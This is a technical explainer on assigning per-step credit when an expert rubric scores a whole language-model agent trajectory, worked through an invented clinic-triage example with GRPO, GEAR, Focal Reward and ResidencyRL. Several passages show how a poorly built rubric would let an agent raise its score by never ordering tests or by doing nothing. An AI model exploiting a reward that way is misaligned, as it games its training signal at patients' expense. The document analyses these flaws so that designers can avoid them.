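# Credit assignment when an expert rubric scores a whole agent trajectory

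## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) traces the name to work by Minsky in 1961 and attributes the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and the problem arises whenever an episode takes more than one action.

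A recent version of this problem concerns agents built on language models, which work through a task over many turns, calling tools and reading the output. For some tasks a program can check the result, for instance by running unit tests on code. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that customer support, open-ended research and many other agent jobs have no such checker, and that building one is often as hard as the job itself. An expert can still list the criteria for good work, and someone can score the finished episode against them. This produces one score for an episode that may contain dozens of decisions, but training needs a score for each decision.

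### A short consultation and its score

Suppose an agent answers patients' messages to a clinic. One patient reports a day of abdominal pain and nausea. In its first turn, the agent either orders an urgent work-up (a same-day blood count and scan) or books a routine appointment for later in the week. In its second turn, it follows up. If it ordered the work-up, the results show an inflamed appendix. Good follow-up then hands the case to a surgeon and tells the patient what to watch for, while bad follow-up closes the case without reading the results. If it booked the appointment, good follow-up tells the patient which symptoms should bring them in sooner, while bad follow-up only confirms the date.

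A *trajectory* is the ordered record of everything the agent saw, said and did in one episode. Each of the agent's turns is a *step*. For example, in *ClinVerse* (2026), a simulated clinic for training and testing medical agents, a controller program opens each case with a limited description of the patient. The doctor agent then picks one clinical action per turn, based on everything that has happened so far. If it requests a test, a simulated laboratory looks up the recorded finding, or predicts one if none is recorded.

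*ClinVerse* scores its trajectories by fixed rules, partly to avoid the inconsistency of language-model judges. The alternative is to use a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria, and a *judge*, a person or language model who reads the trajectory and gives a *verdict* on each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine pass-or-fail verdicts by adding up the weights of the criteria passed and dividing by the total weight. The result is the *episode score*. Here is a small invented rubric for the consultation, where U is the urgent work-up and R is the routine appointment.

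| Criterion | Weight | U, well | U, badly | R, well | R, badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges an examination the same day | 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Leaves the patient with a clinician who will see the case through | 5 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Tells the patient which symptoms should bring them in sooner | 1 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Asks about medicines and allergies | 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
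| **Episode score** | 10 | **0.9** | **0.3** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

An urgent work-up that nobody follows through comes out worst of the four, below a careless routine booking. That may look odd, but something close to it has turned up with a real agent. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, had senior physicians write about 3,300 weighted criteria for 399 cases, and used GPT-4o as the judge of whole diagnostic trajectories. In one case, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy in an unstable patient, their agent ordered the right hormone test and then the right ultrasound, and reached the diagnosis quickly. It failed the criteria with the highest weights all the same, because it neither started emergency resuscitation nor notified the surgical team. (Qiu and colleagues count emergency treatment as outside what they built the agent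 to do, which is fair, though it doesn't change the score.)

Qiu and colleagues used their rubrics to evaluate the agent, but trained it on a reward based on the accuracy of the diagnosis, the choice of examinations and the number of turns. Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubric scores, but for single answers to medical and scientific questions. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a case in between, in which a research agent completes many rounds of reasoning and tool calls before a judge marks its final answer against a rubric. When the judge instead marks the entire trajectory, early steps can earn or lose points directly, as well as through their effect on the outcome.

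### How a score changes behaviour

The agent's current rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π. In a language model the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible step. Training by *policy gradient* adjusts the model's parameters so that some actions become more probable and others less. Schulman and colleagues write the direction of the adjustment as

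g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action the agent took in it. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable in that situation. Ψₜ is a number that multiplies this term. The update raises the action's probability if Ψₜ is positive and lowers it if Ψₜ is negative. E means that the expression is averaged over many trajectories.

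Credit assignment consists entirely of choosing Ψₜ. Schulman and colleagues list several quantities that can serve as Ψₜ and still give the right direction on average, including the total reward of the whole trajectory and the reward that arrives after the action. These quantities differ in how noisy the estimate is from any one batch of trajectories. The advantage gives nearly the lowest noise, but it has to be estimated because nobody knows it beforehand.

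### Value and advantage

The *value* of a situation, V(s), is the total reward the agent will collect from there on average if it carries on with its current policy. In the consultation the only reward is the episode score at the end, so V(s) is just the average score of the episodes that pass through s. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the same average when the agent first takes action a and then carries on with its policy. The *advantage* is the difference:

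A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same situation.

Suppose the clinic agent starts out choosing U or R with probability 1/2 each, and then does the follow-up well with probability p = 0.3, whichever it chose. Write V(U) for the value of the situation after choosing U, which is the same number as the action value of U at the start. Then

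V(U) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

V(R) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53

V(start) = 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.505

and subtracting gives the advantages:

| Situation | Action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | U | 0.48 − 0.505 = −0.025 |
| Start | R | 0.53 − 0.505 = +0.025 |
| After U | follow-up done well | 0.9 − 0.48 = +0.42 |
| After U | follow-up done badly | 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18 |
| After R | follow-up done well | 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07 |
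| After R | follow-up done badly | 0.5 − 0.53 = −0.03 |

In this example, the advantages along any one trajectory add up to the episode score minus the starting value. The urgent work-up with good follow-up scored 0.9, which is 0.395 above the starting value and equals the sum of its advantages, −0.025 and 0.42. So the best of the four trajectories contains a first step whose correct credit is slightly negative, which can't be determined from the score of 0.9 alone.

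The effect on training is easy to compute if a single adjustable number x sets the probability of choosing U first to 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = 0 at the start. The expected gradient is P(U) × P(R) × (V(U) − V(R)), or 0.25 × (−0.05) = −0.0125. An update of size 1 lowers the probability of U from 0.5 to about 0.497. If the follow-up after U has its own adjustable number, the same calculation gives a gradient of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.063, which is about five times as large in magnitude and raises the probability of doing the follow-up well.

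The advantage of a step depends on the *continuation*, meaning whatever the agent (or somebody else) does after that step. U's advantage is −0.025 here because this agent neglects the test results seven times in ten after ordering the tests. An agent that never neglected them would score 0.9 after U and 0.6 after R, which would make U's advantage positive. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that urgent work-ups are bad medicine for this patient.

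*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the credit of a step as the expected difference in reward between the action taken and a stated reference action. Both actions start from the same situation, with a stated way of continuing and a stated way of scoring. Changing any of these conditions changes what the number measures. For example, whether the urgent work-up was a good decision depends partly on who handles the results.

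### GRPO and the rollout group

In practice V is unknown. One remedy is to train a second model, a *critic*, to predict it. Another is to have the agent attempt the same task several times and use the average score as the yardstick. The most common method of this second kind in the rubric literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each task it samples a *rollout group* of G trajectories, scores them R₁ to R_G, and gives trajectory i the advantage

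Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The mean serves as an estimate of the value of the starting situation. Dividing by the standard deviation puts tasks on the same scale whether their scores are widely spread or bunched together. Zhang's survey omits this division, which changes the size of the advantages within a group but not their signs. Every token of trajectory i then receives the same multiplier, Aᵢ. Gandhi and colleagues use groups of six trajectories, and Gunjal and colleagues use sixteen answers per question.

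A group of four trajectories from the clinic might contain one urgent work-up with good follow-up, one urgent work-up with bad follow-up, and two routine bookings with bad follow-up. Their scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.218, which gives advantages of +1.61, −1.15, −0.23 and −0.23. The net push is upwards for the two urgent choices and downwards for both routine ones, although at p = 0.3 the true advantage is slightly higher for R. Another group could easily push the other way, because a score shared by all the steps of a trajectory is a noisy signal about any one of them.

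GRPO also compares only whole trajectories. In the second trajectory, which scored 0.3, arranging the same-day examination earned the only three points and the follow-up lost the other achievable points, but both steps get the same advantage of −1.15.

### Why agents make the problem harder

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a way of assigning credit and the other 13 contribute related work. It sorts them by granularity and method. *Granularity* is the size of the unit that receives credit: a token, a segment of reasoning, a step, or a whole agent in a team. *Method* is how the amount of credit is determined. Some methods sample new continuations from an intermediate point and average their outcomes. Others learn a value function that updates towards its own later predictions, use a language model to assess the intermediate state,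 or measure how much information a step gained. Still others come from game theory, such as Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over all the orders in which the units could have joined. When a rubric scores whole trajectories, the step is the natural unit, so most of the disagreement is about method.

The most visible difference between agents and models that produce a single answer is length. In Zhang's table, a school-level maths answer takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, while an agent repairing software on the SWE-bench benchmark takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang first estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for a 100-turn task than for a single-turn one. Zhang's later statement is safer: length alone doesn't imply a universal multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how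 the updates for different actions vary together.

Other difficulties would remain even if agent tasks were short. A maths solution can be stopped partway and continued again from the same text, or nearly the same text. A tool call or a message to a patient changes the world in ways the text may not record, so resuming from the same point also requires restoring that hidden state. Agents also see only part of the situation they act in. An urgent scan that shows nothing may have been the right order given what the agent knew. Zhang argues that a sound method has to separate three cases: choosing badly with enough information, lacking information that no available action could have supplied, and correctly using a step to gather information. Most current methods assign credit by outcome and don't separate these cases.

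Steps also differ in kind and in how much they affect the outcome. One trajectory can mix planning, choosing a tool, phrasing a query, talking to a user and formatting the output. Zhang uses the term *bifurcation points* for the rare decisions that determine which path an episode takes, often without looking important at the time. The triage choice is a small example. At p = 0.3 it changes the expected score by only 0.05, but it sets whether the follow-up will be worth 0.6 or 0.1.

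Intermediate steps are also hard to check. A reader can check immediately whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. Of the 42 papers that Zhang had coded in full, 32 address this difficulty, more than address any other, though Zhang warns that the 42 are not a random sample. A rubric helps because it gives the judge something to check besides the final outcome, but a rubric applied to the finished trajectory does not specify which step each verdict belongs to.

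The answers to that question fall into four families:

- Share the score equally, as plain GRPO does, and rely on many trajectories to average out the errors.
- Attribute the verdicts afterwards, as in *DRACO*, where the judge cites the steps responsible for each verdict and a fixed formula shifts the trajectory's advantage towards or away from them.
- Grade each step against criteria of its own, as in *TRCA* (2026), which gives positive credit to actions that turn up relevant evidence or complete part of the task and negative credit to actions the environment cannot execute.
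- Estimate values, either with a trained critic, as in *ARCO* (2026), whose warm-up data assign scores to steps under the constraint that they sum to the final reward, or by trying different actions from the same point and comparing how the episodes end.

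## Preparing the rubric score before dividing it

Before a method divides an episode score among steps, someone has to choose how to add up the verdicts, what to do with criteria that don't apply, and how much the judge knows about how the case ended. Some of these choices can reverse what the clinic agent learns about its first step.

### Adding up the verdicts

The consultation scores use the weighted average from Gunjal and colleagues, r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. Each criterion's label sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. A pitfall criterion describes an error to avoid and is worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the 0.9 by not making the error.

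They also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall, and they warn that fixed sums can be brittle. That is a fair reason to prefer the single rating for single answers. But it is a poor fit for credit assignment, because the judge produces no separate verdicts that could be traced back to individual steps.

The explicit sum produces a verdict on each criterion, but the score alone doesn't preserve those verdicts. Two more consultations under the clinic's rubric both score 0.5, with opposite verdicts on all four criteria. In one, the agent orders the urgent work-up, asks about medicines and allergies, and tells the patient which symptoms are dangerous, but then closes the case with no clinician responsible for it. It passes the criteria worth 3, 1 and 1. In the other, the agent just books the routine appointment, which passes only the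 criterion worth 5. GRPO gives both consultations the same advantage, and in a group of just these two, that advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing.

Storing the verdicts along with the score takes little extra effort. For each criterion, the judge should record the verdict, a short quotation from the trajectory as evidence, and the numbers of the steps that decided it. "Not applicable" should be a separate value from "fail", so that the training team can change its treatment later without running the judge again. The quotation lets a second reader check the verdict without rereading the whole episode. The step numbers are the starting point for attribution, and recording them takes the least computation during judging, when the trajectory is already in the judge's context.

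Omissions need a separate convention because no step contains the failure. For example, none of the four trajectories in the original table includes a question about medicines and allergies. The judge can cite the last step at which the question would still have been useful.

### Criteria that apply on only one route

The clinic's four criteria all apply on either route. Suppose the clinic tries a fifth, with weight 5, that requires the agent to read the results of the tests it ordered and act on them the same day. After the urgent work-up (U), the agent passes this criterion if it follows up well and fails it otherwise. After a routine booking (R), there are no results to read, so the clinic has to decide what to do with the criterion. The last two columns of the table give the average score after each choice for an agent that follows up well three times in ten.

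| Treatment after R | U, well | U, badly | R, well | R, badly | Average after U | Average after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth criterion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Drop it | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Fail it | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Drop it, add a route criterion | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Dropping the criterion means leaving its weight out of both the numerator and the denominator. This rewards the agent for avoiding the hard criterion. An agent that picks the two routes equally often now averages 0.475, and it can raise this to 0.53 by never ordering tests, without getting better at either route. The follow-up would have to be good 47% of the time before urgent work-ups raised the average score, compared with 40% under the original rubric.

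Marking the criterion as failed removes that escape and makes U the better choice for this patient. But a patient with mild indigestion needs no tests, and an agent that correctly orders none would lose 5 of the 15 points for not reading the results. Training on this score would therefore encourage the agent to test everybody.

The last row adds a criterion of weight 2 for the route itself, which the agent meets by choosing the urgency that the patient's symptoms call for. That means an urgent work-up for the patient with abdominal pain and a routine booking for the patient with indigestion. The existing criterion about a same-day examination partly covers this, but it would also reward a same-day scan for indigestion. Any weight above about 1.3 puts U ahead here. This is usually the best of the three treatments because an expert can see the judgement about the route and dispute it, though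 somebody has to make that judgement fairly. Where the wording allows, it is simpler to write criteria that apply on every route, as the original four do.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) mix these treatments when evaluating a medical agent in simulated telehealth consultations. They drop the diagnosis score for cases that need no diagnosis, such as prescription refills. If a consultation ends in fewer than six turns without a management plan, they give it the lowest mark on every management item. Criteria about avoiding harm also default to the lowest mark in cut-off conversations, since otherwise an agent could pass them by doing nothing. But an agent that recognises an emergency and refers the patient at once gets full marks for management, however short the conversation.

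### Criteria that presuppose one another

Some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. A clear summary for the surgeon is worth little if the agent wrote it without reading the scan, yet a weighted sum pays for it in full. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a different way to combine the verdicts, called GEAR. Before training, it builds a graph over each rubric, with arrows from parent criteria to the child criteria that depend on them. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's credit that survives if the parent fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation condition, without which the child doesn't apply at all. If p is the judge's score for the child, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

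q = p × Πⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ)

with one factor for each parent j. Because qⱼ is the parent's own adjusted score, a failure early in a chain carries through to everything below it. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose the judge gives the surgeon's summary 0.9 and "read the scan" 0.2, with a strong prerequisite between them. The summary then counts for 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.324. A hard gate, which gives no credit unless the prerequisite passes, would reduce it to zero. If "read the scan" had scored 1, the summary would have kept its 0.9. The missing 0.576 should therefore be assigned to the step where the agent should have read the scan, not the step where it wrote the summary. To make this possible, the record should hold the score both before and after the adjustment.

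The formula also determines, perhaps unintentionally, how to score criteria that apply only on some routes. When a positive criterion's activation condition fails, the criterion adds nothing to the numerator but its weight stays in the denominator, so the agent is scored as if it had failed the criterion. When a negative criterion's condition fails, the criterion has no effect on the score. If the clinic wrote its fifth criterion as a penalty of 5 for ignoring test results, an urgent work-up with bad follow-up would score −0.2, the average after U would fall to 0.13, and the agent would have an even stronger incentive never to order tests.

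Lv and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how they combined the verdicts. The average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-7B was 66.4 with a weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. When they wrote the conditions into the wording of the child criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. It is sensible to try rewording the rubric first, because it is simpler than GEAR and provides part of the gain.

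GEAR also withholds some credit it should give. In an automatic check, it kept only 27% of the judge's score for child criteria whose parents had passed, compared with 19% for hard gates. On human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% and hard gates kept 23%. All the experiments used single responses, so nobody has shown the same gain for agents. The graph also can't represent alternatives, where either of two actions would be acceptable, and this is a limitation for agents because they often have more than one good route through a task.

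### Criteria that improve at different speeds

Fixed weights don't reflect what the agent has already learned. If nearly every trajectory is polite and few contain the right test, politeness still counts at full weight. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) recomputes the weights for every rollout group. It first estimates each criterion's saturation P, which is its average score in the group as a fraction of the maximum, with better responses counting for more. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by (1 − P + ε)^γ, where ε is a small constant and γ is 2 in the paper's experiments, and rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

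The clinic's earlier group of four (two urgent work-ups, one of them abandoned, and two careless routine bookings) shows how this can change an expert's priorities. If we count all four equally and ignore ε, the criteria have saturations of 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their weights change as follows.

| Criterion | Expert's weight | Saturation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day examination | 3 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
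| Clinician who will see the case through | 5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Symptoms that should bring the patient in sooner | 1 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Medicines and allergies | 1 | 0 | 3.8 |

No trajectory passed the criterion that now has the most weight, so that criterion can't distinguish them. Under the expert's weights, the abandoned urgent work-up scored 0.3 and the careless routine booking 0.5. They now score 0.29 and 0.12, which reverses their order. The first step's advantage has reversed too. At the same rate of good follow-up, the average score is now 0.39 after U and 0.18 after R. The agent learns to order urgent work-ups because most trajectories in the group happened to leave the patient with a clinician.

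Still, the method works where Huang and colleagues tested it. Across three language models and six benchmarks of open-ended answers, the better of its two versions beat the best fixed weighting every time, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. They also tried a veto, where breaking a hard rule overrides the other criteria, and a reward based on the worst criterion. With Qwen2.5-7B, these averaged 40.2 and 40.6, while equal weights averaged 43.5. Lv and colleagues also found that hard gates did worse than a plain sum, so strict rules seem to discard too much of the signal.

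Because the weights shift, the same trajectory can earn different scores in different groups, so a critic trained to predict those scores would have a target that keeps changing. A cautious user could keep the expert's weights for safety criteria and reweight only the rest.

### A clinical reward in full

The reward that Liévin and colleagues used for training combines many of these ingredients. Their agent starts from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and talks to patients played by another language model, for up to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls. The simulated patients withhold some information. One, a woman with swollen lips, names her blood-pressure drug only if the agent asks for its name or class. The drug, lisinopril, caused the swelling. In one 16-turn training episode, the agent asked for the name and got the diagnosis right, so much of that episode's score depended on a single question.

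Afterwards, a language-model judge marks 26 items, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5, in six dimensions:

| Dimension | Share of the score | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 |
| Management | 3/9 | 6 |
| History-taking | 1/9 | 4 |
| Communication | 1/9 | 3 |
| Documentation | 1/9 | 9 |
| Conversational style | 1/9 | 3 |

Each mark s becomes (s − 1)/4, so it runs from 0 to 1. The weighted average of the six dimensions, multiplied by 3, gives a primary score between 0 and 3. The judge assesses each of the eight groups of related items or flags in a separate call, so that a warm tone, for example, doesn't influence the mark for a drug dose.

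Penalties are then subtracted from the primary score. The penalty is 2 points for inventing a patient's history and 3 for a contraindicated action. In scenarios with difficult or deceptive patients, extra flags deduct points for missing a critical question (2), missing a danger sign (3) and assigning too little urgency (3). Each formatting error deducts half a point, and long conversations lose between 0.1 and 1 point from the 30th turn on. The total penalty is capped at 3, so the final reward lies between −3 and 3.

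The flags affect the score much more than the graded items do. One extra mark for urgency adds only 0.05 points, because management contributes at most 1 point, urgency has a fifth of the weight within management, and one mark is a quarter of the scale. The flag for too little urgency subtracts 3 points, sixty times as much. An encounter with a normalised average of 0.75 scores 2.25, and a single missed danger sign lowers it to −0.75. Because the penalty is capped, a second serious flag adds no further penalty. An agent that misses a danger sign and later prescribes a harmful drug gets the same penalty as for the first error alone, and no method of dividing the total penalty can recover the difference.

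GRPO receives one number for each trajectory, but the marks show how unevenly the agent learned. Documentation reached its ceiling immediately, history-taking improved fastest over the first 75 training steps, and communication was still rising slowly at the end. Focal Reward is meant to correct this kind of imbalance, but *ResidencyRL* kept its weights fixed.

On 200 new cases with difficult patients, the share of encounters with a good diagnosis score rose from 81% to 88%. Missed danger signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, and missed critical questions fell from 65.5% to 43.5%. The rate of assigning too little urgency barely changed (4.0% before and 4.5% after), despite the 3-point penalty. That rate was already low, and these scenarios made up only 2% of the training mixture, so the agent may have had few chances to learn from that penalty.

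These figures come from the same rubric that trained the agent, so Liévin and colleagues rightly treat outside tests as their main evidence. In blind comparisons of 97 pairs of consultations, board-certified physicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6%. On a benchmark of repeat visits, the agent improved significantly in five of six categories, all except diagnosis and management. Its diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one version of AgentClinic, an independent benchmark, and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

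To check the automatic grading, they compared it with the physicians' preferences in the same 97 cases. The automatic scores favoured the trained agent by a median of 0.61 points where the physicians also preferred it, and by 0.31 where they didn't. So the scores partly match the physicians' preferences but are biased towards the trained agent, probably because it learned from similar scores. The check is limited because only 12 cases fell in the second group, and because the scores came from rubrics written for each case rather than from the training reward. There is good evidence that training helped, but not that these weights and penalties were better than others, because they compared the trained agent with the untrained model and with versions that had example consultations in their prompts.

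### Whether the judge should know the ending

Every judge in *ResidencyRL* sees the true diagnosis. This helps them mark the agent's diagnosis, but it could lead them to mark early decisions unfairly, because the agent made those without knowing the answer. Human experts have the same problem. People rate a decision more favourably when it happened to turn out well, which psychologists call outcome bias.

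In five studies, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*) had undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They rated the quality of the thinking, the person's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them, and they gave higher ratings after good outcomes. A summary by the investment firm NewEdge Wealth describes one case, in which a man chose an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average, over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

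The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, who each rated cases with both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that study with 692 people, using separate groups for good and bad outcomes, and found the bias again.

Physicians reviewing their own specialty are closer to the experts who would grade an agent. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

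The effect has been weaker in senior doctors than in junior ones. When researchers changed the outcomes in descriptions of malpractice cases, primary-care physicians barely changed their views on whether the patient should have seen a specialist, though changing the symptoms shifted their views a good deal. These findings don't establish how a language-model judge behaves, but Caplan and colleagues' design could be used to test this. Researchers would change the ending of a trajectory, keep the early steps, and check whether the judge's verdicts on those steps change.

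Outcome bias does more damage than ordinary noise. Suppose one in five patients with the clinic's opening message has appendicitis, and the doctors agree that this risk justifies a same-day scan. A judge who saw only the opening message would pass the urgent work-up on the route criterion every time, but a judge who goes by the scan result would pass it in only one case out of five. Scoring more trajectories doesn't remove this error, because the hindsight judge never weighs the harm of one missed appendicitis against the burden of four clear scans.

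A commentary published on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends withholding the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel assess the process of care. For an agent, this means showing the judge the trajectory only up to the step in question, having it score the early criteria, and then showing it the rest so it can score the remaining criteria. The early criteria need a separate sheet, because a rubric line such as "hands the inflamed appendix to a surgeon" would reveal the outcome before the judge reads the trajectory.

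Hiding the ending roughly doubles the reading and limits the agent to what the expert already believes. If an unremarkable symptom predicts appendicitis and the expert doesn't know it, only the outcomes can reveal that the agent was right to act on it. Some omissions also become visible only later. A judge who doesn't know that lisinopril caused the swelling might accept "a blood pressure pill" as an adequate answer and not fault the agent for moving on.

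A judge who can't see the ending also can't see how this particular agent follows up, so the urgent work-up's advantage may not be positive even if the judge considers it good medicine.

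## Giving every step the same score

The simplest way to use an episode score is to assign it to every step, as plain GRPO does, and rely on many episodes to separate the good steps from the bad.

An agent's turn usually consists of written reasoning, an action such as a tool call, and a reply from the environment. In the standard multi-turn setup, as described in *Self-Credit* (2026), every token the model wrote gets the trajectory's single advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning, an action or the final answer. The environment's replies serve only as context because the model didn't write them.

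*STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this trajectory-level GRPO. It can work over long episodes. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used multi-turn GRPO for the last stage of training a Minecraft agent, with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for each token. The agent practised on 30 tasks and beat agents with a fixed set of actions on more than 800 tasks, though two earlier training stages also contributed.

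### Right on average

For the clinic agent at p = 0.3, the average score from the start is 0.505. When every step gets the same score, the first choice's credit is the episode score minus 0.505.

| Episode | Chance, given the first choice | Credit from the shared score | True advantage of the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, well | 0.3 | +0.395 | −0.025 |
| U, badly | 0.7 | −0.205 | −0.025 |
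| R, well | 0.3 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| R, badly | 0.7 | −0.005 | +0.025 |

The credit has the wrong sign in half of all episodes. But its average over the U episodes is 0.3 × 0.395 + 0.7 × (−0.205) = −0.025, which is exactly right, and its average over the R episodes is +0.025.

This holds in general. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the shared score at any step into three parts, which in the notation used here are

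R − V(start) = [R − Q(s, a)] + A(s, a) + [V(s) − V(start)]

R − Q(s, a) is the luck after the step, A(s, a) is the step's true advantage, and V(s) − V(start) is how much earlier steps raised or lowered the expected score. In the U-well episode, these terms are 0.42, −0.025 and 0 for the first choice, and 0, 0.42 and −0.025 for the follow-up.

The luck averages to zero because Q(s, a) is by definition the average score after taking that action. The head start doesn't average to zero, but it is the same whichever action the agent now takes. If we call it c, its contribution to the expected update is

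Σₐ π(a | s) c ∇ log π(a | s) = c ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. A number that encourages every action equally can't change any of their probabilities on average. For the same reason, training can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Only the advantage survives, so a shared score gives every step the right expected update, however long the episode is.

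In a single trajectory, luck or a head start can outweigh the advantage and reverse its sign, as the table shows. Li and colleagues therefore present their formula as an argument against shared scores, but the effect is noise, and more episodes reduce it.

Chen and colleagues compared 100 failed trajectories from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with successful ones. In 78 of the failures they found stretches of steps identical to stretches in the successes, and they judged about 39% of the steps in the failures to be valid. Trajectory-level GRPO penalises all of those steps, but it also rewards the same steps when they occur in successful trajectories. So this count too measures how noisy the signal is, and doesn't show that the signal is wrong on average.

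GRPO's baseline departs slightly from the rule, because the group mean includes the score of the trajectory it is compared with. In a group of G trajectories, this shrinks the expected update to (1 − 1/G) of its proper size, or seven-eighths for a group of eight, without changing its direction. The mean is also noisy. *CoRPO* (2025) gives 4 to 16 as the typical group size and notes that the mean falls below the true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. If the clinic's group scored 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the careless routine booking, with its 0.5, would get an advantage of +0.15 before any rescaling, even though its score is just below the true average.

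### Changes that bias the average

The argument above applies to a plain average of score times gradient. Most GRPO code also does three other things, and each can make the average wrong.

When rewards are pass-or-fail, dividing by the group's standard deviation only changes how much each task counts. If the agent passes a task a fraction η of the time, the division multiplies that task's weight by 1/√(η(1 − η)). *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) notes that this favours tasks the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. With graded rubric scores, the division can also reverse the direction of the update for a single task.

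This is clearest in groups of two, where the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. Suppose the clinic agent follows up well 45% of the time. U is then the better choice, averaging 0.57 to R's 0.545. But a U episode outscores an R episode only when its follow-up is good, which is 45% of the time. The other 55% of mixed pairs push just as hard towards R, so the agent learns the wrong choice however many pairs it sees. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that multi-turn GRPO recovers the right direction as the group size G grows, with an error of order 1/G.

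The division also hides how large a difference is. Four urgent work-ups, one with good follow-up, score 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Four routine bookings, one with good follow-up, score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. In both groups the good episode gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so an improvement worth 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one worth 0.6. If the scores differ only because the judge was inconsistent, the division enlarges that inconsistency in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

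*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a reason to keep the division, which it interprets as an automatic adjustment of the step size. The division may also make little difference in practice. In short runs on school maths with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance* reports 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy (two random seeds) without spread division or length normalisation, against 52.6% for the standard version. But those runs used pass-or-fail rewards. For rubric scores, subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread seems the safer default.

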